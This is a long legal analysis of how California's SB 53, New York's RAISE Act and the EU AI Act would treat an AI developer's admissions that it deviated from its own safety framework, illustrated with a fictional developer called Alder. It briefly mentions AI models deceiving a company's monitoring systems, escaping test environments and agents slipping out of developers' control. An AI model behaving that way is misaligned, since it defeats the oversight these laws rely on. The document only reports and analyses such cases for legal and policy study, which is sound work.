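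Under the California Legislature's *CA Ev Code § 1220* (2024), the hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statement when the other side uses it against that party. Alexi, a legal research service, quotes a 2016 appeal decision, *People v. Ruiz*, which held that the section covers all of a party's statements, "whether or not they might otherwise be characterized as admissions". A list of test dates in a system card would therefore qualify even if the developer never called any of the tests late.

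A company can make statements only through people, so the state may also need the California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 1222*, which extends the exception to a statement by someone whom the party authorised to speak about the subject, if there is enough evidence of that authority. A system card on the company's own website easily meets this test. SB 53 even allows a developer to use its system card as the transparency report the Act requires, under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

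An employee's post on social media is harder to use against the company. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, the employee does not have to be an appointed spokesperson, as long as the subject of the post falls within the employee's authority. A senior executive's title is enough to show that it does, but the state would need other evidence for a junior engineer.

New York's equivalent, *N.Y. Civil Practice Law & Rules Section 4549*, covers authorised statements and also any statement by an employee "on a matter within the scope of that relationship", if the employee made it while still employed. The New York Courts' *Admission by Party*, a guide for judges and lawyers, explains that before a 2021 amendment the employee needed authority to speak. In a 2001 case against Wal-Mart, the state's highest court refused to treat an unidentified employee's remark as the company's admission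 because the plaintiff had not shown that authority.

Suppose an engineer who runs safety tests posts that an evaluation due in March finished in May. New York could probably use the post against her employer under rule 4549. The rule would not apply if she posted it a week after resigning, although she could still testify about what she saw. The state could also use a chief executive's announcement of the delay, even if it was based only on a briefing, because New York does not require the speaker to have personal knowledge of the facts.

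These exceptions overcome only the hearsay rule. The evidence must also be relevant, and a California judge can exclude it under section 352 if the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or delay substantially outweighs its value as proof. Privilege can also keep out a statement that meets a hearsay exception (Contra Costa County Bar Association, 2024). These rules are unlikely to exclude a published sentence about when a test finished.

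### Can the developer contradict its own statement?

A developer can argue in court that its system card was wrong. vLex's *Exception—Party's own admission* gives the party's chance to "explain or deny" a statement as one reason California admits it. The developer might show that an employee copied the wrong date into the card, or that the framework did not require the late test. Original test logs would support either explanation much better than an executive's recollection after the state had sued.

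By contrast, the New York Courts' *Judicial Admissions* describes a party's formal concession in its pleadings, the court documents that set out its case, as conclusive in that lawsuit. According to another New York Courts page, the concession must be "clear, unequivocal and deliberate", and the other side then needs no evidence on the point.

Even silence in a pleading can have this effect. In *DeSouza v. Khan*, a New York case about a taxi, the trial judge told the jury there was no evidence of who was driving. The appeal court held that this was an error, because failing to deny an allegation in the complaint counts as admitting it. California also treats important allegations in a complaint as true if the defendant's answer does not deny them.

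California's Attorney General could use this difference to get a binding admission of a fact the developer had already published in a blog post. After suing, the state could formally ask the developer to admit that the test finished on a particular day. Anything the developer admitted in reply would be conclusive in that lawsuit, unless the judge let it withdraw the admission. If the developer denied the date without good reason and the state then proved it, the judge could order the developer to pay the cost of proving it, so a developer that had already published the date would have little to gain from denying it.

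A concession made in a lawsuit binds the developer only in that lawsuit. If a developer conceded in a California case that it had run a test late, New York could use the concession as evidence in its own case, but the developer could still try to explain it.

### Conceding a fact and conceding a violation

"We violated our policy" is a conclusion about what the policy means, which is for a court to decide, whereas "the test ran nine weeks late" is mostly a statement of fact. A company that says it violated its policy might have misread the document, used "violated" loosely, or meant a voluntary policy that SB 53 does not enforce.

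The statement would still help the state, because it shows how the company understood its promise before anyone sued. If a developer wrote in May that it had violated a six-month deadline, a judge would be sceptical when its lawyers argued in November that the deadline was only a target.

Even calling a test "late" involves some interpretation, because it assumes a due date. Anthropic, in its 2024 account of its late tests, and OpenAI, in its replies about GPT-5.3-Codex, each disclosed facts that a regulator could use but left room to argue about what the rule required.

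Developers often add that a delay caused little or no risk. A developer cannot use section 1220 to introduce that reassurance, because the hearsay exception covers only statements offered against the party that made them. If the state quotes the sentence about the delay, section 356 of the Evidence Code lets the developer introduce the rest of the passage on that subject. But to prove that the risk was low, the developer would do better to call the people who ran the test as witnesses.

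### How strong must the evidence be?

Section 115 of California's Evidence Code sets the usual standard of proof in civil cases, more likely true than not, and New York generally applies the same one. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes breaching a framework a crime, so the state does not have to prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt. An admission that the developer cannot explain away would usually be enough to prove the date of a test.

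Whether a judge or a jury would weigh the evidence is less clear in California. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that defendants have no right to a jury when the state seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. A developer sued only for a penalty under SB 53 might argue that this holding does not apply to its case.

EU law has no general hearsay rule. In *Dalmine v Commission* (2007), a case about a cartel in steel tubes, the Court of Justice confirmed that EU courts assess evidence freely and judge it by its reliability. In *JFE Engineering v Commission* (2004), which concerned the same cartel, the EU's lower court held that statements against the speaker's own interests are in principle particularly reliable. A system card that concedes a late test is a good example of such a statement.

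The Commission still has to prove the infringement, and in competition cases the company gets the benefit of any doubt. If the Court applied the same approach to the AI Act, a provider's admission could prove the delay but leave doubt about whether its evaluations were inadequate.

### Can a developer refuse to incriminate itself?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets a person refuse to give evidence that could incriminate them, but corporations do not have this right. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the US Supreme Court reasoned that a corporation gets its existence and powers from the state, which may therefore inspect its records to see whether it has abused those powers. Under *United States v. Kordel* (1970), a corporation that receives written questions must find someone who can answer them without incriminating themselves, so it cannot avoid answering by choosing an employee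 who will refuse.

An individual engineer can still refuse to answer, but only where the answer could expose them to criminal prosecution. This will rarely matter for an ordinary missed test.

Under *Orkem*, the European Commission cannot make a company admit an infringement. The Court of Justice gave individuals broader protection in *DB v Consob* (2021). Consob, Italy's financial markets regulator, had fined a man €50,000 for declining to answer questions in an insider dealing investigation. The Court held that a person can stay silent if their answers could establish their liability for an offence with penalties of a criminal nature. It refused to apply the narrower *Orkem* rule to individuals.

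Neither decision would keep a voluntary blog post by the company out of the Commission's file, because both protect only against compulsion.

### Does legal privilege protect an internal review?

A developer that discovers a missed test will often ask its lawyers to investigate. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications between a developer and its lawyers made to obtain legal advice. Under the federal case *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the privilege can extend to lawyers' interviews with ordinary employees. It covers what an engineer told the lawyer about the test, but not the fact that the test was missed.

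California strongly protects the attorney-client communication itself. In *Costco Wholesale v. Superior Court* (2009), a trial judge ordered Costco to hand over parts of a lawyer's letter that contained facts rather than advice. The California Supreme Court reversed the order because the privilege covered the whole letter. The opposing side could still get the facts from witnesses and business records.

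If engineers investigate mainly to prevent another missed test, their report is an ordinary business record that the state can demand, even if a lawyer receives a copy. The company can also lose the privilege that protects its lawyers' advice by disclosing a significant part of that advice. It can publish "the evaluation finished on 16 September" without risking the privilege, but publishing "our lawyers concluded that we complied" lets the state argue that the company has waived the privilege for that advice.

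Privilege is narrower in EU competition investigations. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the Court of Justice refused to protect communications with a company's in-house lawyers. *AM&S* (1982) limits protection to communications with independent lawyers entitled to practise in a member state. If the Commission can rely on these rules under the AI Act, a memo from a developer's in-house counsel in San Francisco could be privileged in California but available to the Commission.

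### A worked example

Suppose a fictional developer, Alder, uses one document as its frontier AI framework in California and New York and as its Safety and Security Framework in the EU. Alder promises in the document to complete a cyber evaluation of its most capable model every six months. It completes one on 15 January 2027. Alder writes in its next system card, "The cyber evaluation due on 15 July 2027 finished on 16 September, nine weeks late."

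In the table, "proved" means the admission would be enough to establish the point unless Alder produced evidence contradicting it. "Open" means the regulator needs other evidence, and "irrelevant" means liability does not depend on the point.

| What the regulator might have to show | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder or its model meets the thresholds | Open | Open | Open |
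| The model has the required link with New York or the EU market | Irrelevant | Open | Open |
| This version of the framework was in force | Open | Open | Open, but not decisive |
| The framework set a deadline of 15 July | Open, with strong support from the admission | Open, with strong support from the admission | Open, but not decisive |
| The evaluation finished on 16 September | Proved | Proved | Proved |
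| The delay happened after the law took effect | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Alder's evaluations or risk management fell short of Article 55 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Open |
| Alder acted intentionally or negligently | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Open, for a fine |
| The delay harmed someone | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

California's case is close to complete. The Attorney General can use financial and computing records to show that Alder is a large frontier developer, and an archived copy of the framework to show what Alder promised. Alder's best defence would be that the framework allowed an extension and that Alder followed the terms for one. Otherwise, the two sides would mainly dispute the penalty. Alder could argue that only one test was late, that no harm resulted and that it disclosed the delay promptly, though SB 53 does not specify how much weight these facts carry.

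New York would need the same evidence and the link with the state, which is easy to show if New Yorkers use the model.

The Commission would have to prove much more. If the model did not change between January and September and Alder kept monitoring it in other ways, the delay probably did not infringe Article 55. The Commission's case would be much stronger if Alder released a major upgrade in August without testing its cyber abilities. A statement in the system card that Alder had postponed the test to meet the launch date would also help to show intention.

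If Alder's system card had said only that "some evaluations slipped over the summer", the table would change considerably, because the due date and the completion date would both be open questions. If Alder had instead redacted the dates, the state could still seek them after it sued, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to keep the unredacted information for five years. Both laws allow redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, and the developer must describe and justify each one as far as those reasons permit.

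### Is the rule too vague?

Under the US Constitution, a law must give people fair notice of what it prohibits. A developer might argue that "comply with its own frontier AI framework" is too vague to support a $1 million penalty. The state is helped by *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which the US Supreme Court held that courts should be more tolerant of vagueness in economic regulation and in laws with civil penalties.

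The argument is especially weak for a deadline the developer wrote itself. In *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI brought a vagueness claim against AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, objecting that the law did not define "dataset". According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Judge Jesus Bernal noted that xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint with no apparent difficulty. A developer that called its own test "nine weeks late" would have a similar problem if it claimed not to know when the test was due.

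A developer has a stronger vagueness argument against a penalty for failing to apply "appropriate" safeguards. But it chose that word too, and a court could often avoid the constitutional question by finding that the state had not proved a breach.

### Does enforcement violate free speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI argued in the same case that AB 2013 unlawfully forced it to publish information. In March 2026, Judge Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continued.

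A court's answer depends largely on how strictly it reviews the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, which is very hard to do. Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts generally apply to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a US Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, and applies to purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

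Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny because the summaries help people choose between AI products. He drew on *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated required disclosures of economic information about prescription drugs as commercial speech. PPC Land reports that he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech claim, but xAI needed to show that it was likely to win.

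xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten the disclosure rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, agrees that xAI's arguments could reach both laws, but thinks that its claims face significant hurdles.

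While that appeal was pending, the Ninth Circuit decided a case about California's climate disclosure laws that may be more relevant to SB 53. On 9 November it held that the state could probably require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority treated these figures as factual commercial speech. But the court found a separate law requiring reports on climate-related financial risk probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) attributes the difference to the fact that those reports required predictions and value judgements about a politically contested subject.

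The date of a safety test resembles an emissions figure because it is a fact about the company's own operations. A summary of a model's catastrophic risk looks more like a climate-risk report because it involves predictions about events that may never happen. California could reasonably answer that the developer is assessing its own product by its own thresholds, and that customers have an obvious interest in the result. But the climate decision still strengthens developers' argument against SB 53's risk summaries.

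The First Amendment gives developers much less help with a skipped test. A developer that breaks its framework is penalized for what it failed to do, and running an evaluation is conduct rather than speech. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court allowed a source to sue newspapers that had broken a promise not to name him, partly because they had taken on the obligation themselves. A developer could reply that SB 53 forced it to write a framework, but the law did not force it to promise a test every six months.

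If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, it would have to decide whether the duty to comply could remain in force without it. The Ninth Circuit left a similar question about the emissions law to the trial court. Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind California's own courts, where the Attorney General would probably sue, or any court in New York. However, a federal injunction against the Attorney General could stop the state's case.

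The First Amendment would not bar the admission from being used as evidence. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that the state may use a defendant's speech to prove the elements of an offence or the defendant's motive.

### Could the fine be excessive?

The Eighth Amendment prohibits excessive fines, and *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) held that this applies to the states. Under *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a fine is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. In that case, the government tried to keep $357,144 in cash from a man who had obtained the money lawfully but failed to report that he was taking it out of the country. The Court held that taking all of it would be excessive.

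California's courts consider the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes and the defendant's ability to pay. The California Supreme Court used these factors in *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2005), a case about free cigarettes at public events.

Alder's late test would carry a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Alder could argue that it was careless rather than dishonest and that nobody was hurt, but it has annual revenue of more than $500 million and could easily pay. A court would be unlikely to find a $1 million penalty unconstitutional.

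The defence would be much stronger if the state counted every day of the delay as a violation and sought $63 million. A large total would still not be enough by itself, since the appeal court in the pelvic mesh case upheld penalties of $302 million. But those penalties covered about 240,000 violations in the marketing of a medical implant, while Alder ran one test nine weeks late. A judge could also avoid the constitutional question by counting one violation or setting a lower daily penalty.

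In the EU, Article 49(3) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires penalties to be proportionate to the offence. This limit could matter even for a single infringement, because the Commission's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. Fining a large provider 3% of its worldwide turnover for one late evaluation would be very hard to justify, even if the delay infringed Article 55 of the AI Act.

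## Can a developer lawfully stay silent about a deviation?

A developer can usually lawfully stay silent in public about a deviation. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act contain no general duty to announce a missed step, and a developer may never have to disclose publicly that a routine test between two model releases finished late. But it cannot claim that it followed its framework when it did not, or withhold the facts from a regulator that validly demands them. Signatories of the EU Code must also record their deviations in an internal assessment, which the Commission can request.

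Much of what outsiders know about safety lapses comes from voluntary statements. No law required Anthropic to publish its 2024 review of the tests it ran late. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026, and that none of these triggered California's law.

A developer can give up its freedom to stay silent. Anthropic's voluntary policy lets the company depart from the practices described in its risk reports if it reports noteworthy deviations. If a developer put the same condition in its frontier AI framework, staying silent about a noteworthy deviation would breach the framework.

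### Which reports are compulsory?

| Report | When it is due | Who receives it | Must an ordinary missed step appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (California, New York) | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public | Not expressly, but omitting it could make the report misleading |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments (California, New York) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services; New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services | Not expressly |
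| Critical safety incident report (California, New York) | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | The same two offices | No |
| Framework assessment (EU Code) | Every 12 months, sooner after a material problem | Nobody outside the company, unless the AI Office asks | Yes |
| Model Report (EU Code) | By release, with later updates | AI Office | Only if it affects the risks or safeguards described |
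| Serious incident report (EU Code) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Only if it contributed to the incident |

**Transparency reports.** Section 22757.12(c), in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to summarise in its transparency reports the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework. This wording covers only steps the developer took, so a developer that ran five of six promised tests could summarise just those five, provided it did not imply there were no others. If it missed a quarterly test on a model it had released a year earlier, it would not owe a new report.

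**Internal-use summaries.** The developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. A developer that skipped the assessment itself can argue that it has nothing to summarise. That argument would not excuse the breach of its framework, and the state office might well ask why it did not receive a summary it expected in April. If the developer did the assessment but omitted a promised test, the Act does not expressly require the summary to mention the omission.

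The research group LawAI points out that California, New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically, and that three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer. A late evaluation fits none of these categories. Even Anthropic's 11 months without biological-weapons classifiers would not have been reportable unless the lapse had led to the kind of harm the definition requires. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

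Earlier drafts defined incidents more broadly. According to the California State Assembly analysis of the near-final bill, late amendments limited certain categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Even a report of a qualifying incident might not mention the framework, because the state's reporting mechanism has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use.

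In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York has the same 24-hour rule, but its ordinary deadline is 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

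Suppose an engineer finds logs on a Monday showing that a model deceived the company's monitoring systems, and an internal committee confirms ten days later that this was a critical safety incident. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee confirmed it. In New York, the 72 hours would probably start that Monday if a court treated the engineer's knowledge as the company's.

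### When does silence become a false statement?

California's section 22757.12(e) bans "materially false or misleading" statements by a large frontier developer about whether it has carried out and followed its framework. It also prohibits all frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, from making such statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) contains the same two bans. Neither state limits the bans to public statements, so a false answer to an official could also violate them.

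Saying nothing is not a statement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors could not sue over a pure omission under a similar rule on securities fraud, but could sue over a half-truth. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. The decision does not bind a California court interpreting SB 53, but its reasoning fits the Act's wording.

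Under that approach, a system card that states "we ran the following five tests" may be lawful even if the framework required six, but the statement "we ran the tests our framework requires" would be false. A card that describes the five tests under a heading such as "Evaluations under our framework" is a harder case, because many readers would assume the list was complete.

The published framework could also become a misleading statement. If it reads "we test our models every three months" and the developer has stopped doing so, the state could argue that the sentence now falsely describes current practice. The developer would reply that a framework sets out a developer's intentions. That reply is more convincing if the document reads "we will test", and if the developer has missed one test rather than abandoned the schedule.

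General expressions of confidence are safer, but still carry some legal risk. OpenAI responded to the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex by saying it was "confident in our compliance". In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), another securities case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis, such as disagreement from the company's own lawyers.

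### Late and prompt admissions

A late admission can prove that an earlier assurance was false. The fictional developer Alder had a cyber evaluation due on 15 July 2027 and finished it on 16 September. If Alder had also released a model on 1 August with a system card stating that it had "completed every evaluation our framework requires", admitting the delay in September would give the state evidence of two violations: the late test and the false statement. The maximum penalty would rise from $1 million to $2 million in California. In New York it could rise to $4 million if the false statement counts as a subsequent violation.

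If the August system card had disclosed that the cyber evaluation was overdue, Alder would still have missed its deadline but would not have made a false statement about it.

Alder's defence to the second violation would be the exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", which the Assembly's analysis also lists among the late amendments. Alder must satisfy both parts. If the people who wrote the system card relied on a signed record from the testing team that wrongly marked the evaluation as complete, they probably acted reasonably. If they honestly assumed that the test had finished and nobody checked, they acted in good faith, but the state could argue that they acted unreasonably.

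The exception depends on the circumstances in which the developer made the statement, so discovering the error later should not make a lawful statement unlawful. SB 53 contains no express duty to correct it. But if Alder repeated the assurance in October, it would be making a new statement that it knew was false. The state might also argue that Alder kept making the August statement for as long as it left the system card online uncorrected. No court has decided that question under SB 53, and a short, dated correction would avoid the problem.

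A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That is a fair criticism of the ban's effect on interviews and blog posts. It applies less to a large developer's system cards, because the developer must summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model.

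### What must signatories of the EU Code record?

The Code goes further than either state law by requiring a signatory to write down its own deviations. Under Measure 1.3 of the Safety and Security chapter (drafted by Samwald and colleagues), a signatory must periodically assess its Framework and include "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the previous assessment. If these instances and reasons suggest that the signatory might depart from the Framework again, the assessment must also include a plan to prevent that.

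The assessment is due every 12 months after the signatory places the model on the market. It is due sooner if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will materially undermine, the Framework's adequacy or the signatory's adherence to it. A routine test that finished 21 days late could probably wait for the annual assessment, but the discovery that an important safety filter had been off for months would probably require an earlier one. The Code has no exception for minor deviations, so the late test still belongs in the annual assessment.

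A signatory that released its first covered model in September 2025 should have completed an assessment by September 2026. The public is unlikely to see it, and the Code does not require the signatory to send it to the AI Office. Measure 1.4 requires the signatory to give the AI Office unredacted access only to the Framework and its updates, within five business days of confirming them. An update could still reveal a deviation, because the signatory must attach a changelog explaining what it changed and why.

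The AI Office can ask for the assessment. Signatories undertake to keep track of their processes and key decisions so that they can show adherence on request, and the Commission can also formally request the assessment under Article 91. The *Orkem* rule against forced admissions would probably not help the signatory, because it does not protect existing documents. A frank assessment could therefore be used as evidence against the signatory that wrote it.

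**Model Reports.** Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report must contain all the evaluation results relevant to those risks and describe the safeguards, including their limitations. If the signatory has departed from certain security measures listed in the Code, it must explain how its alternatives achieve the same objectives. The Code does not require a list of missed Framework steps, so a report might not reveal a missing executive signature, though a skipped cyber test would normally show up as a gap in the results.

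Signatories must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification for accepting the risks. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. So a company that discovered that a safeguard had been disabled could have to tell the AI Office even if nobody had exploited the gap.

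**Serious incidents.** Under the Code, developers must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within 15. A cyberattack by a model can therefore be reportable even if nobody is hurt, which is usually not the case in California.

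Incident reports under the EU Code are more likely than the American ones to reveal a deviation. The signatory must eventually provide a root cause analysis that covers any failure of its safeguards, and must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If a missed test let a dangerous fault go unnoticed, the signatory should mention the test in its analysis.

The Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it is not yet clear whether this principle will hold in practice. It compares the principle with data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a sanction. The Code's sentence stops the Commission from treating the act of reporting as a confession, but not from relying on the facts in the report.

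### How a regulator can find out anyway

**Whistleblowers.** SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger or that the developer has violated the Act. Failing to follow the framework violates the Act, so an engineer who reports that the developer missed a test required by its framework does not have to show that missing it was dangerous.

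The developer cannot use a confidentiality agreement to prevent these reports, but the section does not cover disclosures to journalists and leaves out most of the workforce. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The California Assembly's bill analysis (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes. A contractor who noticed that Anthropic's classifiers were off could not have relied on SB 53's protection. Employees whom the section leaves out can still use California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of suspected legal violations to the government.

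In Europe, the Code lists a policy of not retaliating against whistleblowers as only one example of a healthy risk culture. The EU's Whistleblower Directive provides stronger protection, and Article 87 of the AI Act applies it to reports of infringements.

Members of the public can also report confidentially through the California Office of Emergency Services' portal, according to the portal's page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But the portal accepts reports of critical safety incidents, so it is the wrong place to report a late test.

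**Internal channels.** SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to let the same group of employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the reporting employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone accused in the report. If an employee reports a missed test in January, the company's leaders should know by about April, and the company would then find it very hard to defend an assurance of full compliance in May as a good-faith mistake.

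Anthropic's procedure for investigating reports of suspected noncompliance with its voluntary policy also produces records. Even if the company never told the public about a report, the records would show what it knew and when. The state could demand them in an investigation unless they were legally privileged.

**Subpoenas.** California's Attorney General can subpoena documents and testimony before filing a lawsuit, and can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. A developer can object that a subpoena is too broad, but cannot ignore it. The Attorney General used subpoenas before suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded mostly with public material and redacted communications, but also that it admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the regulator probably could not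 have worked out from public material.

### Are the reports confidential?

SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblowers' reports from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors cannot use the Act to obtain them. The state will publish an annual summary of incidents from 2027, but Johnson (2025) notes in the news site CalMatters that it will be anonymised, so it will not identify the models involved.

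New York exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public-records law, but the exemption contains a drafting error. It refers to assessments under section 1421, while the duty to send summaries of them is in section 1422. Someone requesting the summaries could argue that the exemption does not cover them. A court would probably reject that argument, because the Legislature clearly meant to keep them confidential and there are no such assessments under section 1421.

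These exemptions limit public access to incident reports but do not limit their use in enforcement. In both states, officials can pass the reports to other agencies, and neither Act prevents the Attorney General from using a report as evidence. By contrast, the federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 generally bars regulators from basing enforcement on information obtained solely through a company's mandatory report, and it keeps the report itself out of evidence.

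Access to California's internal-use summaries is less straightforward. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know", and SB 53 does not expressly authorise it to send the summaries to the Attorney General. A lawyer investigating the developer might have such a need. If not, the Attorney General could subpoena the developer's own copy. A report that the state used in a lawsuit could become public unless the judge agreed to seal it.

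Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it receives. This may keep competitors from seeing a signatory's Framework assessment, but the Commission can still rely on the assessment in proceedings against the signatory.

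## Can a framework be amended afterwards to cover a deviation?

A developer can't undo a deviation by amending its framework afterwards, because the text in force when a required step was due still governs that step. It can amend the framework before the deadline without a regulator's approval. SB 53 allows up to 30 days to publish an amendment, so the hardest case is one that the developer has adopted but not yet published.

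### The rules for amending a framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act allows a developer to weaken its framework, as long as the new version still covers the ten required topics. The main check on such changes is publicity. When Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, it wrote that the law ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly".

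SB 53 doesn't define "material". Extending a testing interval from six months to nine would almost certainly be a material change, while correcting a typo would not. A developer that misses the 30-day deadline commits a separate violation, because the Act penalises failure to publish a required document. The law firm Steptoe cites failure to publish or update the framework as an example of a violation.

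The RAISE Act has the same annual review and 30-day deadline, according to Morrison Foerster. The law firm Davis Polk notes that a developer must justify any material change.

| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer must update | As appropriate, after a review at least once a year | As appropriate, and without undue delay after an assessment that calls for it |
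| Who receives the new version | The public, within 30 days of a material change | The AI Office, within five business days of the signatory confirming the update |
| What the developer must explain | A justification for the change | A changelog with the reasons, a version number and the date |
| Who must approve it | No regulator | No regulator |

A signatory of the EU Code must also keep its Framework "state-of-the-art", which limits how far it can weaken the document. Any test that Article 55 of the AI Act requires remains compulsory whatever the Framework says.

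A developer can also restrict its own power to amend. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to oversee the company. Anthropic must publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect. If a developer's frontier AI framework contained a procedure like this, changing the text without board approval would be a deviation, and the state could argue that the change had never taken effect.

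### Amended before the step fell due

Alder, the fictional developer, had a six-monthly cyber evaluation due on 15 July 2027 and finished it on 16 September. Suppose that on 1 July Alder had adopted and published a new version of its framework that extended the interval to nine months. The evaluation would then have been due on 15 October, and Alder would have finished it a month early.

For any material modification to a framework, SB 53 requires only publication and a justification, so the Legislature evidently expected developers to change their promises. California could object that a duty to comply does little if a developer can remove a commitment two weeks before its deadline, and it might argue that such an update is not "appropriate". But that word appears only in the preceding sentence of the statute, which covers the annual review.

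California courts have allowed something similar in employment law. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), an employer ended a job-security policy of indefinite duration. The California Supreme Court held that it could do so after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice, as long as it did not interfere with benefits its employees had already earned.

The amendment would not undo a duty that had already arisen. If Alder's framework required certain safeguards as soon as a model reached a risk threshold, and a model reached it in June, raising the threshold on 1 July would not excuse the missing safeguards in June.

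### Amended after the due date but before disclosure

Now suppose Alder adopts the nine-month interval on 1 August, when the test is already overdue and nobody outside the company knows. The old text still governs the July deadline. In contract law, a party that hasn't performed by the due date is in breach once that date passes, and the same is true of a promise to finish a test by a certain date.

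On 15 July, Alder had only one framework and did not comply with it. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to comply with "its own" framework, and Alder could argue that its own framework is now the August version. If that were right, a developer could erase any violation by publishing an amended framework afterwards.

Alder has a better argument from cases about repealed laws. In *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), a school board wanted to dismiss a teacher over a marijuana conviction, but the Legislature removed the board's power to do so while the case was pending. The California Supreme Court applied the new law, and the teacher kept his job. Alder might similarly claim the benefit of its own more lenient rule. But in *Mann* the Legislature had decided that the old sanction was no longer justified. It has not changed the penalty in SB 53, and Alder cannot forgive its own violation.

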